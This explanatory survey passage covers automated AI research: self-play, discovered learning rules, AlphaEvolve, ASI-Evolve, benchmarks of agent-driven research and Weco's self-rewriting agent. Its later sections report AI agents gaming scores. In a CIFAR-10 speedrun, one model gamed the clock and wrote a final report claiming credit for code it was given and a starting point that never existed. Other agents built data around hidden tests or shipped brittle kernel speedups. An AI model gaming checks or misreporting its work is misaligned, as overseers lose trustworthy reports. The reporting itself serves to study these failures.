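Chen and colleagues define zero-data self-play as starting from nothing but a base model, but a base model has already learned from a large amount of text. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1-Zero on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this exposure lets the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick out the good ones.

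The results also depend heavily on the starting model. In *Absolute Zero*, coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points from the same method. The weaker Llama model gained 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-written problems. Some "zero" systems begin with more than a base model. The Llama model in *G-Zero* and the AppWorld models in *Explorer-Zero* had already gone through post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a useful assistant or agent. J-Zero used a judge model that other developers had already trained to score answers.

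These systems are therefore more like the original AlphaGo, which imitated people before it improved by reinforcement learning, than like AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero showed that AI could learn Go without human knowledge, but these experiments don't show the same for language models because none of them removes the human text. "No new human-written training tasks" would be a more accurate label than "zero data."

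That still saves a lot of human work. People wrote the text for other reasons, and the same base model can be used for mathematics, programming and household errands, so no one has to supply new examples for each task. This is evidence against Etzioni's view that every new task takes extensive human work, at least where a verifier or a simulator already exists. But people still designed the rewards, filters and penalties. In *G-Zero*, they also wrote a list of suitable kinds of request for the proposer and instructed it to make no more than about one in six requests a reasoning or mathematics problem.

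*Absolute Zero* also comes close to Etzioni's first canary, a machine that sets its own problems. Its model chooses each problem, and Python supplies the label. But the model can only choose among three kinds of puzzle about short programs, and people wrote the formula that determines which problems are worth learning from.

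## Can the learning method itself be discovered automatically?

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but people designed its learning method. Researchers have since built programs that search for parts of the learning method. If such a program found a method better than the best human-designed one, including on tasks it was not tuned for, the middle version of the claim about manual design would be false.

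### One loop inside another

Most of these programs have two loops. The inner loop is ordinary training, in which a learner gets better at a task by following a learning rule. The outer loop changes the rule according to how well the learner did.

Suppose a learner has a single weight, w, which starts at 0 and should reach 10, and its rule is

new w = w + η × (10 − w)

One step of training brings w to 1 if the step size η is 0.1 and to 2 if η is 0.2, so the outer loop keeps 0.2 and might try 0.3 next. People decided that the outer loop may change only η, so it can't adjust w directly or find a rule of a different form. The set of designs that an automatic search can consider is called its search space, which here contains only the possible values of η.

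With a larger search space, the outer loop may find a rule that works only on the training tasks. For example, if it could write any rule and every training task had 10 as its target, it might choose "set w to 10", which scores perfectly on those tasks but is useless for any other target. To guard against this, researchers use many different tasks in the search and test the resulting rule on new ones. The outer loop also takes a lot of computation, because scoring a single rule requires a full run of the inner loop.

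### Programs built from basic arithmetic

Early automatic design mostly rearranged parts that experts had made, such as the layers of a neural network. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to leave as little of the design as possible to people in *AutoML-Zero*. Their system builds learning programs from 65 operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The team excluded derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

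Each program has three parts. Setup runs once, Predict turns an example into an answer, and Learn receives the correct answer and can change what is in memory. All three start out empty. The inner loop runs each program on labeled examples and then tests it on new ones. The outer loop imitates evolution. It picks a few programs at random, copies the best one, usually makes a random change to the copy, and discards the oldest program in the population.

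Good programs are extremely rare in this search space. Even for fitting a simple linear relationship, only about one random program in ten million did as well as the standard method. The team compensated by testing 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core. At that rate, a five-day experiment on 10,000 cores tests roughly ten trillion or more.

In one experiment, a neural network labeled the examples. When the search used a single task, the winning program contained that network's weights as fixed numbers instead of learning them. When the search used 100 tasks that each needed different weights, the winning program was a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight affects the error. Researchers had made this program easier to find by allowing only the operations that such a network needs.

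In the main experiment, the team removed that help and used tasks such as telling two kinds of object apart in tiny pictures. The best program was right 84.06 percent of the time, against 82.22 percent for a hand-designed two-layer network that the team had tuned with the same total amount of computing. It also beat the network by 0.4 to 3 percentage points on three other picture collections. The program contained several known techniques, including adding noise to the inputs and combining the weights from different stages of training. Which techniques appeared depended on the tasks. When training was limited to 10 passes through the data, all 30 runs produced a step size that shrinks during training, compared with 3 of 30 runs when training had 100 passes.

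But the hand-designed network was a modest baseline. AutoML-Zero could not express convolution, which much better image programs already used, and it had no loops, so it had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. People also had to inspect the winning programs and replace expressions that happened to give a good step size only on the tasks used in the search. The search rediscovered basic parts of machine learning from very little, but it did not find a method better than the best human one.

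### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

In the same year, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that it was an open question whether a program could find alternatives to the basic ideas of reinforcement learning. One of these ideas is the value function, a forecast of future reward like AlphaZero's v. Five of the same researchers, including David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, returned to the question in *Nature* in 2025. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe DiscoRL, a system whose learning rule is itself a neural network.

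AlphaZero's designers decided what its network should predict and wrote an equation for its loss. A DiscoRL agent also chooses actions, but it produces extra predictions that have no preset meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and defines the loss for both the actions and the predictions. The two loops are roughly:

inner loop: new θ = θ − α × ∂L/∂θ

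outer loop: new φ = φ + β × ∂R/∂φ

Here θ stands for an agent's weights, φ for the meta-network's weights, L for the loss that the meta-network defines, and R for how well the agents perform after learning from it. α and β are small step sizes. To calculate the outer derivative, the system has to trace how a change in φ alters the loss, how that alters the way the agents' weights develop, and how that in turn alters the reward they get. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn by a random rule.

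Many agents share one meta-network, each in its own environment. The team discovered two rules this way, using different environments:

| Rule | Environments used in the search | Unseen environments used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen (video games with computer-generated levels), DMLab-30 (tasks in 3D worlds), Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The Atari games, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) |

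Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat the best existing methods on some benchmarks and was competitive on others. Disco57's Atari results are less informative because the search had used the same games. It also did well in unseen environments with very different images and available actions, which is much better evidence that the rule is general. The rule still worked for agents with many more weights and more training data than those in the search, and it improved as the team added more varied and difficult environments.

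Although no one specified that they should, the extra predictions came to contain information about future events, such as large rewards and how varied the agent's choices would soon be. The discovered rule is therefore more than a human-designed equation with better-tuned numbers.

Discovering the learning method took a lot of computation. The system runs hundreds of agents in parallel, and tracing the effect of the meta-network through their learning is so demanding that the team had to develop special methods. One of these recalculates intermediate results instead of storing them.

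This is the strongest evidence here against the middle version of the claim, but it covers only one part of the learning method. People still decided that agents should learn by following the slope of a loss, and they designed the agents' networks and the outer loop, which is itself a learning method. As with AlphaZero, though, people build the outer loop once, and the rule it discovers then trains agents in environments nobody designed the rule for.

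A practical disadvantage of the rule is that it is a network, which is hard to interpret, rather than a program that people can read. Real and colleagues made this point about earlier learned rules.

### Language models that rewrite code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches through readable programs as AutoML-Zero does, but a language model proposes the changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with four steps:

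1. The system picks a program from its database, along with several other successful ones.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. It makes the suggested edits and runs the new program through an evaluator, a piece of code that returns one or more scores.
4. It stores the new program and its scores in the database for later rounds.

The database keeps a varied set of good programs so that the search doesn't get stuck improving a single idea. Programs first go through tests that need little compute, and only those that pass go on to tests that need more.

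AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of suggestions, compared with AutoML-Zero's trillions of random programs. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but the main reason for the gap is clearly that a random edit nearly always makes a program worse, whereas a language model has learned from human code and research papers which edits are sensible. AlphaEvolve therefore uses a great deal of human knowledge that AutoML-Zero lacked. The search still matters. In tests on two mathematical problems, results were worse when every suggestion started from the original program instead of building on earlier improvements.

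Google used AlphaEvolve on several parts of the systems that train and run its AI models:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported result | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| How a program for multiplying matrices divides up its work | 23% faster on average, and 1% less training time for Gemini, Google's language model | Timing on real chips, with half of the cases held back for testing |
| How Google assigns jobs to its machines | Recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources | A simulator, then measurements in its data centers |
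| Low-level code for attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other | 32% faster | Random inputs, then confirmation by experts |
| A circuit in a future AI chip | Fewer unnecessary bits | Verification by chip designers |

The circuit improvement is the weakest of the four results because engineers' other tools also found it later in the design process. The matrix result is the most relevant to AI training, and it also saved human time. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve cut several months of dedicated engineering to days, while Google DeepMind wrote in its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), that the reduction was from weeks to days.

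A large gain in one component may do little for the whole. A program that runs 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time. If that reduced total training time by 1 percent, the program must have accounted for about 5 percent of it, so even eliminating its running time would save only about 5 percent. Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and noted that each round of using AlphaEvolve's improvements to build a better AlphaEvolve takes months.

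These four changes reduce the computing needed for the same calculations without affecting what a model learns. AlphaEvolve has also redesigned learning procedures. In one case, it started from a standard program that uses gradient descent to search for ways to multiply matrices. After 15 rounds of changes, the program had a different update rule, added random noise, and an extra penalty that pushes its answers toward multiples of one half. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the best method known since 1969 needed 49. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes a case closer to self-play, in which AlphaEvolve found learning algorithms for games with hidden information that beat the best existing ones.

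### New designs for language models

An AI system can also search for language model designs. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) used one to look for a form of attention that needs less computation. In standard attention, a model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. Linear attention instead compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, so the computation only doubles. DeltaNet is a human-designed version of linear attention.

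ASI-Evolve uses a loop like AlphaEvolve's, but it can also look up notes from earlier research, and a language model writes a short analysis after each experiment for use in later rounds. Over 1,773 rounds, it produced 1,350 candidate designs. The system first trained each one as a very small model with about 20 million weights, then retrained the promising ones with about 340 million. At that size, 105 designs beat DeltaNet. The team chose five of them to test with 1.3 billion weights and a hundred times as much text.

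| Design | Made by | Benchmarks used in the search | Held-out benchmarks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | People | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Mamba2 | People | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | ASI-Evolve | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| HierGateNet | ASI-Evolve | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| ContentSharpRouter | ASI-Evolve | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 |
| PathGateFusionNet | ASI-Evolve | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 |
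| AdaMultiPathGateNet | ASI-Evolve | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

The best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points overall, nearly three times Mamba2's lead of 0.34. But it gained 1.52 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search and only 0.25 on the held-out ones. HierGateNet's gains were more even, at 0.83 and 0.66 points. These margins are also small compared with the differences on individual benchmarks. On one set of yes-or-no questions, another human design, Gated DeltaNet, scored 6.6 points lower than DeltaNet, which alone lowered its overall average by almost half a point. The results are good evidence that an automatic search can match skilled designers on this problem, but weaker evidence that it can clearly beat them.

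Most of the 105 successful designs also drew on existing ideas. Xu and colleagues traced about half to the notes on human research and 44.8 percent to the system's own earlier experiments, and classed only 6.6 percent, or about seven designs, as novel. The search changed the design of the attention layer but not the low-level code that runs it, so the new designs may run slower than human designs that engineers have optimized for particular chips.

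The same system looked for improvements to GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Instead of comparing each answer's reward with the group average, as GRPO does, one of the new rules compares it with every other answer separately. In its simplest form:

advantage of answer A = average of tanh(reward of A − reward of B) over all other answers B

The tanh function keeps the differences between −1 and 1. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and rewards are 1 or 0, a correct answer gets 12 × 0.76 / 15, or about 0.61, and a wrong one gets about −0.20. GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58, the same three-to-one ratio. So for right-or-wrong rewards, this part of the rule changes how much each question affects training but not the relative weight of its correct and wrong answers. The rule also randomly drops some of the tokens that would have affected the model most.

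After 300 rounds, ten new rules beat GRPO on a small model, and three of them also beat it in every subject tested on a larger model. The best rule raised the larger model's score on olympiad problems from 45.9 to 51.0 percent, and on the 2024 AIME from 20.0 to 31.7 percent. The AIME gain is less impressive than it looks, because the test has only 30 problems and the gain is three or four of them.

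### What did people still fix?

People set limits on all four searches:

| System | Search space | Score | Starting point | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Programs with three parts and 65 possible operations | Typical accuracy over several tasks | Empty programs | Telling apart pairs of picture categories |
| DiscoRL | Rules that the meta-network can express | Performance of the agents | Random weights | 57 Atari games, later 103 environments |
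| AlphaEvolve | Changes to the blocks of code that people mark | An evaluator written for each problem | A working program, which can be very simple | Chosen for each problem, such as typical matrix sizes |
| ASI-Evolve (attention) | Attention layers that avoid quadratic cost | Training loss, benchmark results and a language model's judgment | DeltaNet, and about 150 notes from 100 papers | Predicting text, then ten benchmarks |

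The newer systems start with more human knowledge but can search through much more complicated designs. AutoML-Zero reached a two-layer network from scratch, whereas ASI-Evolve started with the results of a whole research field and produced designs that compete with the best in it.

Writing the score also takes work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to improve a probe, a small program that detects something by reading a language model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best possible one. To get this result, the researchers designed an environment, tried a small run, and worked out why results on held-out data lagged behind the score AlphaEvolve was raising. They then did a larger run and fixed the computing bottlenecks it caused.

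Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, applied open systems similar to AlphaEvolve to ten problems in computer systems research. One system found a method for dividing a large language model's work among processors. It balanced the load as well as the best existing method and ran 13 times as fast. None of the systems improved on the human solution for cutting the cost of moving data between clouds. Most runs took a few hours and cost no more than $30. The main lesson for users was that the quality of the evaluator limits the quality of the solutions.

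These systems design and test solutions, but people still choose the problem, build the evaluator and write up the results. In a survey by Cheng and colleagues, more than 30 researchers said they spend about 40 percent of their research time designing and testing solutions. If automation eliminated that time, a project would still take about 60 percent as long. The researchers worked in fields such as networking and databases, so the share may differ in AI research.

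### Do discovered methods work on new tasks?

A search can easily find a method that suits only its own training tasks, as the gap between ASI-Evolve's results on its two sets of benchmarks suggests. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, a system built to measure this. DiscoGen gives an AI agent part of a learning method to design and some datasets to experiment on, then tests the finished method on datasets the agent has never seen. For example, an agent might use two image datasets to design a loss function for image recognition, and DiscoGen would then train a new network with that loss on a third.

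DiscoGen can combine its parts into about 99 billion tasks. Nearly all are variations within multi-agent reinforcement learning, one of its 14 areas, so they are less varied than one might expect from the total. In a fixed test, agents started from empty files and wrote either one part of a method or all of its parts at once. The baseline was a standard human-designed method.

| Model running the agent | Working solutions, one part | Working solutions, all parts | Elo on known datasets, one part | Elo on hidden datasets, one part |
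|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-designed baseline | – | – | 1,111 | 1,133 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 71.3% | 40.5% | 1,019 | 999 |
| Devstral2 | 55.2% | 39.3% | 963 | 924 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.5% | 17.8% | 907 | 944 |

None of the agents matched the baseline overall, even though all of them were free to write the same well-known method. Agents beat the baseline on some individual tasks. Many attempts failed because the code had errors or assumed data of exactly the same size as in the known datasets. On the one-part tasks, the agents got more tries until they had three working solutions, but the baseline still did better.

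For two of the three models, the baseline's lead grew on the hidden datasets. Against DeepSeek-v3.2, the lead rose from 92 to 134 Elo points, which means the baseline's share of comparisons won rose from about 63 to 68 percent. For GPT-OSS, the lead shrank slightly. So there is some overfitting to the known datasets, but the larger problem was that these agents were not yet good at designing learning methods. All three models are open-weight and came out in 2025, and stronger models may do better.

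Giving the agents a working method to improve, instead of empty files, raised DeepSeek-v3.2's success rate from 75.4 to 92.4 percent on a smaller set of tasks, but many of the resulting methods stayed close to the original. Starting from working code therefore makes a search more reliable but may make it less likely to find something new.

Practicing on more varied tasks also helped. Goldie and colleagues had another language model rewrite the agent's instructions 30 times, based on how the agent's methods performed. On hidden datasets from new tasks in familiar areas, the agent reached an Elo rating of 965 when all 30 revisions used the same task and 1,067 when each used a different one. In areas the revisions never covered, the rating rose from 983 to 1,024, though the uncertainty ranges for those two figures overlap. The instructions from a single task focused on its details, while those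 from 30 tasks gave more general advice about machine learning.

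## How far can AI agents improve AI systems when given a score to raise?

DiscoGen's agents could not match a standard human-designed method when they had to write one from empty files. Other researchers have given agents the easier task of changing working code to raise a score. AlphaEvolve and ASI-Evolve also raised a score, but a fixed program chose which candidate to change next. An agent instead reads the code, picks an experiment, runs it and decides what to try next. People don't have to tell it how to improve the system, but they do have to find a score that rises only when the system gets better.

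### One file, one number, five minutes

The simplest version is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released in March 2026. An agent tries to improve the training of a small language model on one graphics processor by repeating four steps:

1. It reads the training script and the results of earlier experiments.
2. It edits the script. It may change the network, the rule that adjusts the weights, or anything else in the file.
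3. The script trains a new model for exactly five minutes.
4. A fixed evaluation program scores the model. The agent keeps the edit if the score improved and otherwise goes back to the previous version.

The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen. A model needs one bit if it gives the correct next byte a probability of one half, and it needs fewer bits when it gives that byte a higher probability. Counting by bytes instead of tokens keeps the score comparable if the agent changes the model's vocabulary.

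The agent cannot change the file that loads the data, change the evaluation code or install new software (techntrek, 2026). A person writes the agent's instructions in ordinary English in a third file. Fortune (2026) reported that some critics saw little new in the project. Programs have tuned training settings automatically for years, so it is fair to ask whether an agent does this better.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe et al., 2026) compared LLMs with classical algorithms on Karpathy's task. Each method got 24 hours of training time, in three separate runs, and started from a score of about 0.991.

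| Method | What it could change | Best score, averaged over runs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random guessing | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | The whole script | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES, a classical tuning method | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | The whole script | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical tuning method | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
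| CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 together | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

An agent restricted to the 14 settings did worse than random guessing because it kept trying small variations on the same configuration. Claude Opus 4.6, which was free to rewrite the script, came within 0.0002 of TPE, which could only adjust the 14 settings. Each method's results varied by about ten times that much from run to run, so the two tied. Being able to redesign the whole network therefore helped Claude very little.

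The method that combined CMA-ES with a language model did best. CMA-ES proposed the settings, and the language model could revise them on about 30 percent of trials. In one case, a smaller model changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better. CMA-ES starts without this information, which the language model learned from human text.

Opus 4.6 is now several generations old, and newer models have done better in speedruns, which are contests to train a given model to a given quality as fast as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May 2026 two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The better one, using Claude Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 training steps, 2 percent fewer than the human record of 2,990. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers a later round of 153 attempts by 18 models,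 in which Claude Fable 5 needed 2,726 steps. Each attempt used eight processors for up to eight days. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods found this way would work for training real models.

Small gains can also be luck. Suppose an unchanged script's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.001. If an agent tries 100 edits that have no effect, the best of them will typically look about 0.0025 better than the original. This happened in a speedrun test by METR, a group that measures what AI agents can do. The Decoder reported that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent. A higher score is only weak evidence of improvement until someone repeats the measurements.

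### How often do agents change the way a model learns?

An agent can raise a score by finding a better training algorithm or by training the model for longer with better settings. Only a better algorithm would help with very different models later. To separate the two, *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ten research repositories, each containing a starting model and the code for one type of training algorithm. These types include reinforcement learning, learning from human preferences, removing weights from a model, and averaging the weights of several models.

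An agent has four hours on one graphics processor to improve the algorithm. It can check its ideas any number of times with a substitute for the final test that takes less compute. When the time is up, the benchmark keeps only the agent's code and runs it from scratch for up to 12 hours. An evaluator hidden from the agent then scores the resulting model. The repository's original code goes through the same procedure.

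The ten tasks use different measures, so Chi and colleagues put them on one scale. A model that has learned nothing useful gets 0, the shipped algorithm gets 0.1, and the best conceivable result gets 1. Above the shipped algorithm, the formula for most tasks is

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (result − shipped result) / (optimum − shipped result)

In one task, for example, the supplied algorithm trains a model that solves 17 percent of a set of Sokoban puzzles. A submission whose model solves 54.9 percent scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.379/0.83, or about 0.51.

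Chi and colleagues tested six systems at different levels of reasoning effort, for 29 configurations in all. The mean score over the 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. The shipped algorithm scores 0.1 and the optimum scores 1.0, so the overall mean is about 7 percent of the way from one to the other, and Claude Opus 5's mean is about one sixth of the way. In 124 attempts, the system produced either a result worse than the shipped algorithm or no usable model.

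Most of the optima are out of reach, so one sixth is a better result than it sounds. One task's optimum is a model that predicts every word of a text with certainty, and another's is a perfect score on a programming benchmark from a model with only 1.5 billion weights. Chi and colleagues didn't test human experts, so we can't tell from the scores how far the agents are from a good researcher. But the agents often failed to beat the existing code, even though they could see it.

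Opus 5's average also depends heavily on Sokoban, where it got a perfect score in three of its five configurations. Without Sokoban, the average falls to about 0.205.

A language model classified the submitted changes for every system except Kimi K3. Of the 263 submissions with changes it could classify, 141 did not change the learning procedure. They changed only how long the model trained, its settings, which saved version to keep, or how many weights to train. The other 122 changed the loss, the source of supervision, the update rule or the training data, and their mean score was 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the 141. This doesn't prove that changing the learning procedure caused the higher scores, since stronger systems did it more often. From the lowest to the highest level of reasoning effort, the share of submissions that changed the learning procedure rose from 8 to 64 percent, and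 the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

The perfect Sokoban scores came from agents that gave up on reinforcement learning. They generated puzzles, labeled each step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. The labels are task knowledge in the same sense as for Deep Blue and AlphaGo, except that an AI system supplied them. The benchmark's rules allowed this, and it is an excellent solution for someone who wants a model that solves Sokoban. But it doesn't improve reinforcement learning on problems where nobody can compute the best move, which is where a better training algorithm should help.

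In the pruning task, the supplied code removes 70 percent of a language model's weights in one pass, which leaves the model with a perplexity of 53.4. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. One agent added two rounds of training after the removal and brought perplexity down to about 13. In the averaging task, another agent first built a faster way to test combinations of 72 models, cutting the time per test from about 190 seconds to 0.38 seconds, so it could compare several methods properly. Chi and colleagues think most submissions lacked this habit of building a good way to measure results before acting.

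Much of the human work in this benchmark went into setting limits on the agents. For Sokoban, the instructions forbid importing outside puzzles or trained weights, reconstructing the final test, and writing a lookup table for it. In another task, any overlap between the training data and the final test voids the run. Chi and colleagues could reuse most of the text of these rules across all ten tasks, but each task still needed its own list of what had to stay fixed.

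### A faster record and a gamed clock

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as ships and frogs. The goal of its speedrun is to write a program that trains a network to 94 percent accuracy as quickly as possible on one A100 graphics processor. In July 2026, when the record was 1.98 seconds, a team of evaluators gave Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five attempts each to beat it, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

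Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve the record program. The evaluators then started the models from an older one and measured gains of about 23 percent. Most of this came from shortening the training, which the evaluators had lengthened beforehand as a safety margin, so that the starting program would reliably reach 94 percent.

Fable found a real improvement by training the network first on pictures shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels, then on 28 × 28, and finally on the full 32 × 32. A 24 × 24 picture has 576 pixels instead of 1,024, so the early steps take much less computation. The network learns a little less from each small picture and needs slightly more steps, but the total time falls. After the audit, Fable's best program took 1.828 seconds, 7.6 percent less than the record.

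The idea is common in speedruns on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, but no public CIFAR-10 record had used it. METR (2026) classes a speedrun idea as "shallow" if it adjusts a setting, "moderate" if it is an adaptation that takes expertise, and "deep" if it is novel or an unobvious transfer from another field. By those definitions, Fable's change is probably moderate. Fable used some form of it in four of its five attempts. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both considered the idea but never tried it, in one case because Opus 4.8 wrongly believed that existing programs already worked that way.

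During the attempts, the timing program credited Fable with a 22 percent improvement, about three times the real one. Much of the difference was specification gaming. The specification was the time between two readings of a clock, and Fable found several ways to shorten it without making training more efficient:

- It prepared all the altered copies of the training pictures before the clock started, which would have brought the time down to 1.766 seconds.
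- It resubmitted essentially the same program many times in the hope of landing on a faster machine. Choosing fast machines could lower the time further, to 1.726 seconds.
- It had the program sleep for 60 untimed seconds so that the processor could recover from its power limit, which saved about 0.009 seconds.

To separate these from the real speedup, the evaluators read the submitted code and the records of the attempts, and checked whether each change made training faster or only changed what the clock measured. They changed the timing program to count preparation work for every competitor, used the same type of machine throughout, and averaged results over many machines. Then they removed the gaming from Fable's program and ran it 200 times, compared with only 4 to 16 runs for each version during the attempts.

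Fable's notes are of limited help in such an audit. In them, Fable generally used the word "genuine" only for changes to the algorithm and its low-level code, which suggests that it could tell the machine lottery from real progress. But it also treated preparing the pictures early as a legitimate speedup. In one final report, Fable took credit for parts of the record program that it had been given, and claimed an improvement from a 12-second starting point that never existed. Much of the gaming began after Fable had declared its work finished and received an automatic message to keep improving the score. By then it had few real improvements left to find, and its only remaining instruction was to make the number smaller.

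The CIFAR-10 speedrun has one of the simplest specifications in AI research, yet people still had to decide after the fact what counted as training, including whether to count the preparation of images. Go needs no such decision because its rules determine who has won.

### An agent that rewrites another agent

The agents so far improved a model or a training program. AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, improves a research agent. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco announced it on July 14 as the first experimental evidence that recursive self-improvement works. Weco's own paper came out in September. In it, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe two loops:

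1. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a task, some code and a fixed budget in dollars. It edits the code to raise a public score and then submits one solution.
2. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the code of the first. The new version attempts every task, and its solutions are scored on private data that it never sees. If the average private score beats the best so far, the outer loop keeps the rewrite and continues from there.

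Only the harness changes, which is the code that controls what input a language model gets and what it works on next. The language models stay the same, with Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer one.

In eight days without human help, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own product, an agent its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two more runs, the outer loop kept two and four rewrites.

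The run used these scores to choose which rewrites to keep, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the run. The last column shows how often the agents gamed another set of tasks, described below.

| Agent | Programming contests | Machine learning contests | Research code | Weather forecasting | Gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 | 55% |
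| After 47 rewrites | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 | 39% |
| After 85 rewrites | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 | 32% |
| Weco's product | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 | 39% |

The gains over the starting agent are large and carry over to new tasks. The comparison with Weco's engineers is less one-sided than "eight days against two years" suggests. The final agent clearly beat Weco's product on programming contests, but the product scored slightly below even the starting agent there. The two are level on research code, and their difference on machine learning contests is about as large as the uncertainty. Weather forecasting is a single task with three attempts per agent, but the result is encouraging because nothing like it had appeared in the run and both rewritten agents found the same kind of solution every time.

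Some of the changes are easy to understand. The starting agent always works on its best solution so far, while the final agent spreads its effort over five strategies. The final agent also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the whole history. On two of the benchmarks, this made its prompts about 50 times shorter late in a run, which leaves room for more experiments when spending is limited. Other parts are hard to interpret, and Srikanth and colleagues don't know which of them matter.

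Scoring rewrites on private data kept the outer loop from accepting changes that did not hold up on new data. About a quarter of the rewrites it scored and rejected had beaten the current best on the public score.

To measure gaming, Weco had the agents speed up kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. The agents saw only how fast a kernel ran by itself. Weco then used the kernel in training a real model and counted it as gaming if it crashed or kept less than half of its speedup. The gaming rate fell from 55 to 32 percent, although the outer loop never selected for less gaming. There were only 38 cases, so the number counted as gaming fell from about 21 to 12, and the final agent's lead over Weco's product is about three cases. One possible cause of the drop is an instruction, added during the run, to write solutions that generalize, with a reminder about the hidden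 tests.

One accepted change also repaired a scoring script that had been marking every test in a task as failed whenever one crashed. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system fixed the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. That is reassuring about this repair, but the repair also shows that a rewrite could affect how its own score was calculated. Some of the rise in the score may have come from fewer crashed evaluations.

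### Was the improved agent better at improving?

Weco's human-built product did all the rewriting during the eight-day run, so the run does not show whether the improved agent was also better at improving agents, which recursive self-improvement requires.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting the agent from rewrite 47 in charge of the outer loop. They compared it with Weco's product in the same role, giving each three runs of 50 steps from the same inner agent. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the product. The improved agent got near its final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the product, so it may have been faster. They call the result inconclusive because each had only three runs, and more would have cost too much.

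AIDE² shows that an agent can improve another agent's code enough to beat good human work on some tasks. It doesn't show that the process speeds up, because the improved agent did about as well as the human-built one in the outer loop, which is just enough to keep improvements coming. The code around a model also has limited room to improve while the model stays the same.

### Can AI systems guard the score and write it?

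If people have to audit every gain, auditing could become the slowest part of the work. The team behind PostTrainBench, another benchmark, had to audit its whole leaderboard again after agents built training data around hidden test questions. In METR's speedrun test, agents froze weights or stopped training the moment they reached the target, and METR needed the speedrun's human maintainer to tell such brittle gains from legitimate ones. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) recounts both cases and tests whether language models could take over the checking.

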